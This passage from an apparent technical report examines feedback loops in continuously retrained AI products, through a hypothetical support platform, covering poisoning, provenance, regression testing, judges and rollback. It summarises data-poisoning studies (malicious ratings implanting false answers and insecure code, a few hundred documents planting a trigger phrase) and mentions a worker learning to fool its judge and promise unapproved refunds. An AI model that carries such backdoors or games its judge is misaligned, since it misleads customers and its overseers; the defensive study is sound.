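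If each percentage point above an even split becomes 1.5 points the following week, A's lead grows from 2 points to 3, then 4.5, and by week eight A has all the traffic. By then A really is better than B, so the company's data will confirm the router's choice. But B never had the conversations it needed to improve, and the shop that wrote it might reasonably stop contributing.

The company could send some requests to a random workflow, or limit how much training data any one workflow supplies. The table shows A's share of traffic under each rule.

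| Rule | Start | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 6 | Week 8 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 52% | 54.5% | 60.1% | 72.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% of requests assigned at random | 52% | 53.6% | 56.6% | 62.1% | 72.1% | 95% |
| 40% of requests assigned at random | 52% | 51.6% | 51.3% | 51.1% | 50.9% | 50% |
| At most 60% of training data from one workflow | 52% | 54.5% | 60.1% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

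Assigning 10% of requests at random reduces the weekly multiplier from 1.5 to 1.35, so A still wins, but more slowly, and B keeps 5% of the traffic. The lead shrinks only if the company assigns more than a third of requests at random. Doing so doesn't harm customers while the workflows are equally good, but if one were bad, many customers would get worse results.

Once A reaches the 60% cap, extra traffic no longer brings it extra training data, so its lead stops growing at 15 points. A cap of 50% would restore an even split within a week, though the company would have to discard some of A's conversations. Meta's 3% cap on conversations from any one character has a similar purpose, and Bell and colleagues limit the number of stored examples per model.

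Random assignment also helps the company compare the workflows, since both get the same mix of customers. If 10% of requests are assigned randomly, each workflow gets about 50 comparable conversations a week. With success rates around 70%, the difference between them has a standard error of about 9 points after one week and 3 points after ten. But this only compares the workflows as they are now. To learn which would be better with equal support, the company has to train both on equal amounts of data.

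The multiplier of 1.5 is invented, and a real one could be below 1, in which case early leads would fade without intervention. Evidence from a public repository shows, however, that popularity can be a poor guide to quality. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, report that 0.0015% of the models on Hugging Face, or about 30 of two million, account for 95% of downloads. They tested more than 2,000 models from four families and in every family found rarely downloaded models that beat the popular ones. One rarely downloaded version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.0% on school maths problems, compared with 83.2% for the best popular version.

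Some of the smaller gains, such as 0.8 points overall for one Qwen family, may be luck, because the highest of several hundred scores tends to overstate a model's ability. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of preference, since many people download an official model to fine-tune it. Hugging Face does not retrain models on their users' conversations, so the study cannot show that an early lead caused the gap. Poor information is a more likely cause there, since more than 90% of the hidden gems had no published results for the tasks at which they excelled.

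Kahana and colleagues also describe a way to find good models with few test questions. The method tests every candidate on the same small set of questions, immediately cuts the field to 100, and uses the remaining questions to test the survivors. With an average of 50 questions per model, the chosen model's average rank was between first and fourth, depending on the family. The support company could test new workflows on recorded requests this way, but a refund conversation is harder to mark than a maths answer.

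### Who rates and who leaves

Ratings raise a similar problem, because the people who give them may differ from those who don't. Suppose 200 of the platform's 1,000 customers are frequent buyers, and 10% of them rate their conversations, compared with 1% of the other 800. The frequent buyers then supply 20 of the 28 ratings. If 70% of frequent buyers and 30% of the others prefer very short replies, 38% of all customers prefer them, but about 59% of raters do. The company would then train the worker to write in a style that most customers do not prefer.

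Weighting each group's ratings by its share of customers would correct the figure to 38%. This works only if the raters in each group resemble the rest of the group. It would not help if only the angriest tenth of frequent buyers gave ratings, and it cannot account for a group that gives none.

Customers who leave are missing from the company's current logs. If 900 customers are satisfied 80% of the time and 100 are satisfied 30% of the time, average satisfaction is 75%. If the 100 leave, the average rises to 80% even though no reply has improved. To learn what they needed, the company would have to look elsewhere, for example by contacting a random sample of former customers. Shops can leave too, and each one takes all its customers with it.

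Even users who stay may want different things. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) adapted separate agents to individual users and found that, on average, 69.3% of the users' expertise reflected standards shared by their community. On writing tasks, every agent made by merging these met personal criteria better than the original agent, but some met the shared criteria less reliably. This suggests that a platform should try to separate common standards from personal taste before training a shared model, which simply averaging contributions does not do.

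### Deliberate manipulation

Some users contribute in bad faith. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. In some of these messages, Tay repeated what users told it to say, so the episode is weak evidence about the effects of training.

More recent experiments test training directly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user who could only write prompts and rate the answers could change what a model told other people. Its experiments used open models with about seven billion parameters, trained by preference learning on 2,000 examples, 10% of them malicious. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the share of false answers rose from 5% to as much as 65%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a release gate that relied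 on such tests would have missed the attack.

The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. At this scale, false facts mostly did not appear, and a run in which 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were malicious produced them in only 16% of answers. The exception was code, where 60% of solutions contained an insecure pattern. A second training method gave much lower figures, 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues did not test commercial systems, which may filter feedback before using it.

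Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a large volume of honest data often does not protect a model from a few malicious contributions. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included documents designed to make a model write gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred of these documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In fine-tuning experiments too, the number of malicious examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

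These results concern simple behaviours and unscreened data. In a related test, further training on clean data gradually weakened the planted behaviour. The number of malicious examples does not always determine the effect by itself. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the effect of 1,500 malicious examples survived dilution with up to 400,000 clean ones, but the effect of 500 declined as the researchers added clean data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity also depends on how far its training has progressed. An operator therefore can't treat 250 or any other number as a safe limit.

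The findings imply that a percentage cap is a weak defence for a large platform. If each contributor may supply 3% of 100,000 training conversations, one dishonest contributor can supply 3,000. The company would also need an absolute limit, applied jointly to accounts that appear to belong to the same person. A safer policy lets a new contributor's workflow run for the contributor's own shop but keeps its conversations out of shared training until someone has reviewed a sample.

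### Records, permission and withdrawal

An operator who wants to review or remove a contribution has to know where it went. Provenance is the record of where each model and dataset came from and what people used it for. Public repositories often lack this record. Liu and colleagues excluded adapters without licence information, and found that some of the rest did not fit the model they were supposedly made for. They could not determine why most public adapters failed to help, partly because few came with details of their training.

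Software can record much of this automatically. *Model Share AI* (Peters and Parrott, 2023) describes a platform that ranks submitted models on test data, part of which it can keep secret, and stores details of each model's design. Operators can replace a deployed model when someone submits a better one. *Gypscie* (Porto, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gives every dataset, model and processing pipeline an identifier and version number, and records which data each model was trained on. A rainfall forecasting project in Rio de Janeiro uses it. The support platform would need the same information for every conversation, including the versions of the workflow, adapter and model that produced it.

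Permission is harder to record because one contribution can involve several people. A shop can license its workflow to the company, but the resulting conversations also contain customers' words. A contributor may allow one use but not another. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) proposes a way to train an adapter so that it works alone but may become unreliable when merged with others. The paper recommends labelling such adapters clearly, since a platform that unknowingly merged one could damage its own model.

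Withdrawal is easiest with a design like FlexOlmo. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, which required no retraining, the model became worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks. The guarantee of removal is strong because no other expert had learned from the news data. Some of an expert's data may still leak while the expert is in use. Given the openings of 10,000 documents from the maths expert's training data, the combined model reproduced 0.7% of them almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen them.

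A user's contribution is hard to remove from an averaged model because other users' later contributions build on it. Suppose a shop withdraws after ten rounds of fine-tuning and averaging. The company that runs the model can delete the shop's uploads and subtract them from its saved averages, but this does not undo what other contributors' versions learned from a starting point that included the shop's changes. To undo that, the company would have to return to the last version before the shop joined and ask everyone else to repeat their work from there.

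On the support platform, the company can delete a workflow in minutes. If it restarts training from the base model each week, it can also leave the workflow's conversations out of the next version's training data. That data would still include conversations from other workflows, with replies from a worker that had learned from the withdrawn one. Traits can pass between related models even through unrelated text, so searching those replies for the shop's wording would not find all of its influence. The company also cannot rerun the past months with the same customers and a different worker. It can honestly promise to stop using a contribution and to exclude the contributor's own data from future training, but to remove every trace, it would have to discard all later conversations.

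## Measuring change across many versions

A release gate that compares each new version only with the previous one can let quality decline over many releases. Suppose the support company accepts any version whose resolution rate is at most one percentage point below the previous version's. After ten releases, the rate may be ten points lower, although every release passed. At Cursor's fastest pace, ten releases take about two days. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor runs its test suites before each release to look for significant regressions, because a new checkpoint may be worse in unexpected ways.

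### Choosing what to compare with

Drug researchers call this decline bio-creep. A new drug can be approved if it is nearly as good as an existing one, so if every trial uses the most recently approved drug as its standard, the standard can fall over time. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. The approval rule let a new version lose up to five percentage points on one measure if it improved on the other.

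Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Any two consecutive updates together therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the gate tested updates only against the latest approved version, both measures ended significantly below where they had started.

Testing only against the original version also failed. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for fifteen steps and then alternated between stretches of decline and improvement. By then, even a model much worse than the current one could beat the original, so the gate had the same effect as approving everything. Feng and colleagues controlled the decline by comparing each candidate with every version approved so far. Their guarantees assume a roughly constant patient population, which may not hold for a product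 that shapes its own traffic.

Rerunning hundreds of old versions is impractical, but rerunning a few gives most of the benefit. Comparing the current version with the previous one catches sudden breaks, while comparing it with a frozen early version reveals slow decline. The best version so far is also worth keeping, because a product that has climbed from 70% to 85% could fall back to 70% without scoring below the early version. On the support platform, the frozen copy has to include the router, worker, prompts and tools. The company should still update the documents this copy uses, or the old version will fail for quoting last year's refund policy.

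The company should run all of these versions on the fixed test set and use new tasks to check whether the fixed ones have leaked into training. Suppose version 1 scores 80% on the fixed set and version 40 scores 88%. The company then writes 1,000 new tasks, and both versions score 79% on them. The new tasks may be slightly harder, but that affects both versions equally, so the eight-point gain on the fixed set probably comes from familiarity with its tasks.

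### How many tasks a comparison needs

The company needs about 25,600 independent trials per version to tell a success rate of 80% from one of 79%, assuming a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (the test's statistical power).

Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce this number a great deal. Most tasks are easy or hard for both versions, and a paired test ignores them and looks only at the tasks where the results differ. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the required number of tasks, which is equivalent to

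N = 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ²

where δ is the difference in success rates and *d* is the share of tasks on which exactly one of the versions succeeds. The constant comes from the chosen false-alarm rate and power, (1.96 + 0.84)². For 80% against 79%, the numbers are as follows.

| Tasks on which the versions differ | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 32.6% (results unrelated) | 25,600 |
| 16% | 12,600 |
| 10% | 7,800 |
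| 5% | 3,900 |
| 3% | 2,300 |

Across 40 comparisons between different models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. The reduction should be larger for two checkpoints trained a few hours apart, because they probably agree more often. Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to meet the usual standard.

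A language model can also answer the same question differently each time, which adds noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends asking each question several times and averaging the scores. If question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repetition can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. The relative size of these two sources of noise depends on the test. On MATH500, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the noise from random answers was typically more than twice the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging helps more there.

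Related tasks provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The support company would have the same problem if its test conversations came from only a few shops.

### False alarms and missed declines

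A company that tests a checkpoint every five hours tests about 34 a week. If all the checkpoints are equally good, testing each on one measure at the 5% level still produces an average of 1.7 false alarms a week. With twenty independent measures, about 22 of the 34 checkpoints would trigger at least one false alarm. Engineers who see that many false alarms will probably start to ignore them.

Standard corrections make the significance threshold for each test stricter as the number of tests grows. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies them to every comparison an analyst runs, including those the analyst might have left out of the report. To get only one false alarm in twenty weeks from a single measure, the company has to lower the threshold from 5% to about 0.15%, which roughly doubles the number of tasks it needs.

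Watching a running test and stopping it as soon as the result looks significant also produces false alarms. Kotawala reports that a test that allows this needs a threshold about twice as high. Feng and colleagues instead set an error budget for the whole series of releases. Each test uses part of the budget, and the company recovers it as old tests drop out of the period under review or, in one variant, when a new version proves better than the previous benchmark.

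Reducing false alarms can increase missed declines. Suppose the company blocks a release only if a 500-task test finds a significant drop, and the two versions differ on 10% of tasks. The test would detect a one-point loss only about one time in ten, so finding no significant drop would be weak evidence that the new version is no worse. The company could instead require evidence that each new version is less than one point worse than the previous one. An equally good version would then need about 6,200 tasks to have an 80% chance of passing.

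Slow declines take far fewer tasks to detect over a longer interval. If each checkpoint loses 0.1 points and consecutive checkpoints differ on 3% of tasks, detecting the loss between two consecutive checkpoints takes about 235,000 tasks. Over a week the loss adds up to 3.4 points. Even if the first and last checkpoints differ on 10% of tasks, about 670 tasks are enough to detect that loss. The company could therefore use a quick test for large breaks at every release and a larger weekly comparison for drift.

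### What an unchanged average can hide

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate for image classifiers as the share of all cases that flip this way. Suppose two versions of the support worker each resolve 800 of 1,000 test conversations, but the new one fails at 60 that the old one resolved and resolves 60 that the old one failed at. The resolution rate is unchanged, but the negative flip rate is 6%. If all 60 negative flips are conversations about customs refunds, a shop that sells mainly abroad will find the product much worse.

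Negative flips also occur in language tasks. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found them in text classifiers after even slight changes to training. For larger language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) reports more negative flips when an update brings a smaller overall gain. Products with frequent updates may be especially at risk, since most of their updates are small.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) measured both gains and losses by asking each of 2,000 exam questions ten times. It counted a question as changed only if the shift was too large to be ordinary variation in the answers.

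| Update | Average accuracy | Questions that improved | Questions that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 37.0% to 38.6% | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 44.9% to 47.7% | 15.3% | 12.7% |

On questions where Llama's score changed, the median change was five correct answers out of ten. Llama got worse at physics and better at law, economics and psychology, while Qwen got worse at law and better at the other three subjects. The evidence for Qwen's losses is weaker, because randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many losses.

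Asking Llama each question only once missed 42% of the questions that had changed, and a quarter of the changes it did find were noise. Cacioli estimates that three answers per question are enough for good reliability. All four models are small. Each update was a full release, so checkpoints a few hours apart would probably show less turnover.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared possible warning signs that an update will break a request, using six pairs of open models. In one example, Qwen 2.5 correctly answered that the blue whale is the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen 3 answered the howler monkey. On multiple-choice questions, the best warning sign was low confidence from the new model. On code and harder maths, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models assigned to the same answer often helped.

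Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, because the old model fails at things the new one has learned. An operator would also have to keep both models running.

Averages over different kinds of behaviour can hide drift in the same way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two small models fine-tuned on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The models became more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but a single score across all the questions would not have shown the change.

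One of the two models could reason before answering. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked normal even when three quarters of the medical advice in its training had been harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A company that shortens the reasoning to save money at busy times should therefore test its model with the shorter reasoning too.

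### Finding the component at fault

A composite system needs tests at two levels. Component tests run the router on requests with known categories, the worker on fixed inputs, and the judge on conversations with known outcomes. Workflow tests run the whole system and check whether the customer's refund arrived. A component can improve on its own test while the workflow gets worse, as happened in the vision system Wu and colleagues studied. A workflow score can show that there is a problem but not where it is.

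Engineers can locate a fault by restoring the old version of one component and rerunning the same tasks. Suppose the company updates its router and worker together, and the workflow's success rate drops from 80% to 74%. The table uses invented numbers to show two possible explanations.

| Router | Worker | If the new router is faulty | If the new parts do not fit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 80% | 80% |
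| New | Old | 74% | 79% |
| Old | New | 80% | 81% |
| New | New | 74% | 74% |

If the new router is faulty, restoring the old router recovers the whole loss and restoring the old worker recovers nothing. If the new router and new worker are incompatible, restoring either old part recovers most or all of the loss. An engineer who restored only the old router would see the score recover in both cases and might mistake an incompatibility for a faulty router. Telling the two explanations apart requires testing all four combinations of old and new routers and workers.

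*CARE* (2026) describes this kind of replay for customer-service agents. It varies the model, the instructions and the tools separately, and labels the cause unknown if replay can't isolate one. This caution matters in a training loop because a company that blames the model for a broken refund tool may train the model to work around the tool.

Replay works best for single steps. Once the restored worker writes a different reply, the customer's recorded answer no longer fits, and the rest of the conversation needs a real or simulated customer.

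*SETA* (2026) measures how strongly each component's errors are associated with failures of the whole system. This lets engineers use many test cases at once, but the associations can be misleading. If a vague request causes errors in both the router and the worker, both components' errors will coincide with system failures, even if correcting the router would not prevent those failures.

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, shows how hard this can be. In spring 2026, three changes made the tool worse: a new default for how much the model reasons, a caching bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. Anthropic reports that each change affected different traffic at different times, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent decline. At first the company could not tell users' complaints from normal variation, and its tests did not reproduce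 the problems.

The instruction to write less had passed weeks of internal testing, according to InfoQ (2026). Broader ablations, which remove one piece of a system at a time, later showed a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic reverted the instruction four days after releasing it. None of the three changes involved retraining. If one had, conversations from the faulty period could also have entered the next version's training data.

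### Differences nobody thought to test for

Every test described so far requires someone to decide in advance what to measure. Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler address this limitation in their research agenda, "Supervising AIs Improving AIs". They worry that small tendencies could grow as models help produce their successors' training data. For example, a model with a slight bias against some group might remove favourable texts about that group as "implausible" when cleaning a data set, making the next model more biased. The same could happen with a writing style or a political opinion, and nobody can prepare a test for every possibility.

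They propose to collect many outputs from the old and new versions, group them by meaning, and have another model label each group. If a group labelled "positive statements about geese" contains nine outputs from the new version for every one from the old, training may have made the model more likely to praise geese. A language model could then judge whether the change fits the purpose of the training. On the support platform, this might reveal that a new worker offers vouchers to customers who asked for refunds, even if no test mentions vouchers.

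Pope later helped build a working version, described in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026). Its one important change is to group the prompts instead of the outputs, so that both models answer the same questions. One language model reads pairs of answers and proposes a difference. Another is given new answers, is not told which model wrote them, and tries to work that out from the proposed difference. The method keeps only the differences that pass this test after a correction for the number of attempts.

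The team first planted 36 traits, such as an interest in music or a desire for power, by adding an instruction to one copy of a model. The method recovered the trait in every run, and on average 65% of the unrelated groups of prompts revealed it. Some traits, such as support for gun rights, rarely appeared unless the prompts touched on a related subject.

The method also found side effects that nobody had planted. After other software had changed ten facts in a Llama model, some of them about places such as Albania, the model kept bringing up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated answers. It also became more willing to justify harm. A conventional test based on yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change. In another model trained to forget Harry Potter, the method found no change in answers to personality questions, but it did find that sentence completions had become vaguer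 and less accurate.

These results largely support the agenda's central idea. The method is also inexpensive, at about nine cents per proposed difference, or around $18 for the 200 proposals for each altered model. But it can find only differences that appear on the chosen prompts, and it may miss rare failures. The planted traits and edits also probably made the models differ more than two consecutive checkpoints would. For a product with frequent updates, a weekly comparison with a frozen version would therefore be more likely to find differences than comparing each release with the previous one.

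A method closer to the original proposal also works. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) has a language model list the differences between pairs of answers from two models, then groups them. This method performed about as well as a more technical one that feeds both models' answers through a third model and compares the internal features they activate. Developers with access to the weights can also compare the two models' own internal features, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does. That paper treats its results as leads that need confirmation by other means.

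### When the measuring instruments change

The support company retrains its judge along with the worker, so a change in the score may come from either. The judge in the earlier example approves 90% of successful conversations and 10% of failed ones. If 70% of conversations succeed, the judge approves 66%. If retraining raises its approval of failures to 20%, it will approve 69%, although the worker is no better. If the worker's true success rate also fell to 66%, the retrained judge would approve about 66% of conversations, the same as before.

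The company can avoid this by keeping a frozen judge for measurement, separate from the one that selects training data. Kaplan argues that such a judge need not be perfect. If it has the same biases when it rates the old and new versions, they cancel out, unless the change is entirely of a kind the judge cannot detect. In a training loop, the biases are less certain to cancel, because the worker may learn to fool even a frozen judge. The company therefore still has to check a random sample against payment records.

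Freezing a judge is harder if another company runs it. Kaplan cites a study of ChatGPT-5 in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months, although the researchers used the same model name both times. A judge with downloadable weights avoids this problem. A null test checks the measurement itself by comparing two samples from one unchanged version. If the difference is not close to zero, the measurement is at fault.

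Test tasks can leak when engineers run them through the live product and the platform logs them as ordinary conversations, so the company should label its own test traffic. Users may also paste in questions from public tests, and a search for exact copies will catch only some of these.

A fixed test set also loses value if the company uses it to choose among versions, even when no task leaks. Suppose 34 equally good checkpoints take the same 1,000-task test, and any two differ on 10% of the tasks. The highest score will typically be about 1.5 points above the average by luck alone. If the company picks that checkpoint, it should measure the checkpoint's quality on other tasks.

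Users also change. People used to instant refunds may give a thumbs-down to a reply that would have delighted them a year earlier, so ratings can fall while the service improves. They may also learn to phrase requests in ways the worker understands, which makes the worker look better. To separate these effects, the company could give a small random group of new customers the frozen version for a few days and compare their ratings with those of other new customers from the same week. The drawback is that some customers get an older and possibly worse service.

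### Signs that feedback is getting stronger

Feedback strength can rise while every quality score stays level. One early sign is a falling share of replies that staff write without the worker's help, counted separately for each type of request. Another is training data that comes from fewer workflows or contains more near-identical replies. Habits that nobody is training for, such as longer answers or more apologies, are a warning if they grow by a larger amount with each version. The company can also repeat the estimates of feedback strength described earlier to see whether they rise, though one unusual week can distort them.

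A widening gap between the judge's scores and the share of refunds that arrive suggests that the loop is following its own signals more than the stable one. Meta similarly treats a gap between reward-model scores on two kinds of traffic as a warning sign. Neither gap proves that feedback has grown stronger, because a flaw in the judge or the reward model could also cause it.

Comparing customers who randomly receive different versions gives better evidence. The two groups start out alike, so if their later requests, ratings or rates of return differ by more than chance would explain, the versions caused the difference. If equally large changes to the worker produce larger differences than they did six months earlier, the system's influence on its own data has grown. A Christmas rush alone would not produce this result, because it brings more refund requests to both groups.

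## Release checks, rollback and legal duties

Measurement can reveal that a loop is going wrong, but the support company also needs ways to prevent and undo the damage. The published evidence for such safeguards is mostly indirect, coming from laboratory loops and from incidents in products that lacked a safeguard rather than from live comparisons with and without one.

### Safeguards before and during training

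A quarantine keeps new conversations out of training for a fixed period. It guards against ratings given before the outcome is known, such as a thumbs-up for a promised refund that never comes. If refunds take up to ten days, a two-week quarantine gives the company time to check the payment records and review samples from new contributors. The main argument for waiting is that a few bad lessons can do a lot of harm, as the early collapses in Kongsilp's simulated shop showed.

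The drawback of a quarantine is that each version learns from older data. In the one-model recursion, a two-week quarantine makes this week's version depend on the version from three weeks ago instead of last week's. An error that would have halved every week now halves every three weeks. A runaway error also grows more slowly, but the quarantine doesn't remove its cause.

A reserved share of fresh data protects against collapse and helps correct errors the worker has inherited, but producing it takes staff time. If the company trains on 10,000 replies a week and wants 10% of them to be fresh, staff must write 1,000 replies without seeing a draft. At five minutes each, that takes about 83 hours a week, or two full-time jobs. By Hardt's first formula, about 35% of an original error would remain after ten rounds, compared with 11% if staff wrote twice as many replies. The experimental support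 is fairly good, since keeping a tenth of the original data prevented most of the decline that Shumailov and colleagues observed. But their models only imitated text, and a product with a good judge might need less fresh data.

The frozen judge that measures progress must stay separate from the one that selects training data, or a change in the judge could be mistaken for progress. In the unpublished deployment that Darbari and colleagues mention, the stricter rule had lowered quality. After a language model judge took over release decisions, quality rose to 3.15, above its level before that rule. But a judge also gave the quality scores, so the gain may partly reflect the two judges favoring the same kinds of output.

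Frozen judges go out of date, as Meta's reward models did within one batch of preferences. When the company replaces its measuring judge, it can run the old and new judges on the same conversations for a few weeks. If the old judge approves 66% and the new one 69%, the company should subtract about three points from later scores before comparing them with earlier ones.

Limiting how far each version may move from a reference model during training restrains traits that the reward slightly favours. It also restrains useful learning, so the company will want to update the reference occasionally. In the earlier sycophancy example, a fixed reference kept agreement with false beliefs at 23%. If the company adopted the latest version as its reference every quarter, agreement could still reach 86% within a year. The company therefore needs to compare each proposed reference with the original model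 as well as with the one it would replace. The experimental evidence comes from restarts that Roe and colleagues tested. Meta's ceiling on win rates is a cruder limit with weaker support.

### Safeguards at release and afterwards

A release gate doesn't protect against a version that skips it. Darbari and colleagues propose tracking the share of releases that completed every required check, with a target of 100%. Their gate also lets an operator delay, isolate or retest a component, rather than only pass or fail it.

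In a staged rollout, the company might give a new version to 1% of customers, then to 10%, and then to everyone. This limits the number of people who encounter a fault before the company notices it. On a platform with 100,000 conversations a day, one day at 1% covers 1,000 of them. A fault that occurs in one in 20 conversations would appear about 50 times that day. A fault that occurs in one in 10,000 would have less than a 10% chance of appearing that day, and a 63% chance on a day when 10% of customers have the new version. Staged rollouts slow releases and require the company to run two versions at once. A slower rollout of the sycophantic GPT-4o would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have prevented the launch, because users in the A/B test had responded well.

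Some harms take months to appear, such as customers gradually no longer returning. The company can detect them by keeping a randomly chosen holdback group on an old version. Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 customers stay on the old version and about 80% of all customers return within six months. The company could then reliably detect a difference in return rates of about 3.6 percentage points. The holdback group misses six months of improvements, and engineers have to maintain the old version and fix its security flaws. Assigning whole shops to one version or the other would stop the two groups from influencing each other through shared workflows, but it would make the comparison less precise. The operators with documented loops describe shorter tests, such as Meta's week-long ones, so the argument for a long holdback depends on harms that would not show up within a week.

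Finally, somebody needs the authority to stop the loop. The clearest evidence for this is that OpenAI launched GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. On the support platform, this authority could go to the head of customer care, who has no release targets to meet. The company could write down the triggers in advance, such as more than one false refund promise in 1,000 checked conversations. Stopping may mean pausing training, closing the training set to new data or restoring an old version, and the company should be able to do each separately. Some stops will be false alarms, but for a product updated weekly, these do little more than delay an update.

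### What a rollback has to restore

Restoring an old model's weights does not remove what the company built while the faulty version was running. Suppose a mistake in the reward rule teaches version 14 of the worker to promise unapproved refunds. Customers rate these replies highly. The company has no quarantine, so it trains version 15 of all three models on those conversations and discovers the fault at the end of week 15.

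A version ledger records what went into each item. For this fault, it might contain the following entries.

| Item | Made from | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Router 13, worker 13, judge 13 | Log of week 12 | Restores all three together |
| Worker 14 | Log of week 13 and the faulty reward rule | Withdraws it and corrects the rule |
| Router 14, judge 14 | Log of week 13 | Keeps them for later testing |
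| Log of week 14 | Conversations with version 14 | Excludes replies and ratings from training, keeps payment records |
| Router 15, worker 15, judge 15 | Log of week 14 | Withdraws all three |
| Log of week 15 | Conversations with version 15 | Treats it like the log of week 14 |
| Customer notes from weeks 14 and 15 | Workers 14 and 15 | Checks them against payment records |
| Workflow 57 | A shop's tests with worker 14 | Suspends it until the shop retests it |

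If the company restored only worker 13, the false promises could return in several ways. The worker might read a note saying that a customer's refund had been approved and repeat the claim. Judge 15 learned from delighted customers, so it would favour replies that promise money. Workflow 57 might lack an approval step, because worker 14 never seemed to need one.

The old logs would also remain. If the company trains on the latest four weeks, weeks 14 and 15 make up half of the next training set. If a fifth of the accepted replies from those weeks contain a false promise, a tenth of the whole set does too. Restarting from the base model would not help, because the false promises are in the training data.

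Router 14 and judge 14 may both be sound, but neither has run with worker 13. A rollback is also an update, and an untested mix of versions can fail even if every part worked before. The company therefore restores the last complete set that ran well, then tests whether it can safely bring back the newer router.

To find the affected items, engineers mark worker 14, then everything made from it, then everything made from those items, until they find nothing new to mark. The resulting list can include items the fault never reached. It also grows with each update. Over two weeks, weekly updates add two versions, while updates at Cursor's fastest pace add 67. An operator working that fast may have to roll the system back to the day of the fault and keep only later records that don't depend on the models, such as payments.

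Gypscie, the catalogue that Porto and colleagues describe, could supply much of this ledger. However, users decide whether to register one item as a new version of another, so a link could be missing if someone forgets to register it. The support company would also need entries for customer notes, prompts and release decisions.

A ledger cannot undo the effects on customers. Those who received a false promise still expect their money, and some may have learned to demand refunds that the policy does not allow. Their messages will enter the next log even after a perfect rollback. Darbari and colleagues propose rollback time as one measure of a release system. In a composite system, the company should count the time until the data, notes and workflows are clean, which may take much longer than reloading the old weights.

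### How fast should the rounds be?

The case for short rounds is that they keep data on-policy and let the operator correct faults sooner. Jackson and colleagues add that Composer's training signal is noisy even with on-policy data, so each round needs large batches and uses billions of tokens. Few products have enough traffic to supply that much data every five hours. The published A/B test supports live training in general, but it did not compare five-hour rounds with weekly ones, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the shorter rounds.

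Short rounds help most with faults that users notice quickly. Suppose one company can ship a correction in five hours and another ships only once a week. If users notice a fault within an hour, it lasts about six hours at the first company and up to 169 at the second, about 28 times as long. If users take 30 days to notice the fault, it lasts just over 30 days at the first company and up to 37 at the second, and by then the first has released 144 more versions built on the faulty one. This comparison overstates the faster company's advantage, since the slower one could roll back in an emergency.

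The evidence for waiting comes from cases where problems did not show in early results, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o and Kongsilp's self-judging agents, which got worse after a promising first week. Neither case tested whether slower updates would have produced a better system. There are also theoretical reasons to wait when a model strongly influences its data.

Slow feedback can also make frequent corrections harmful. Suppose the worker apologises too much, and each update subtracts the full excess measured in the data from its current behaviour. One update solves the problem if the data is current, but if the data is two rounds old, the company keeps correcting after the excess has gone. An excess of 1 then becomes 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3 and 4 in successive rounds, so the worker swings more and more widely between too few apologies and too many.

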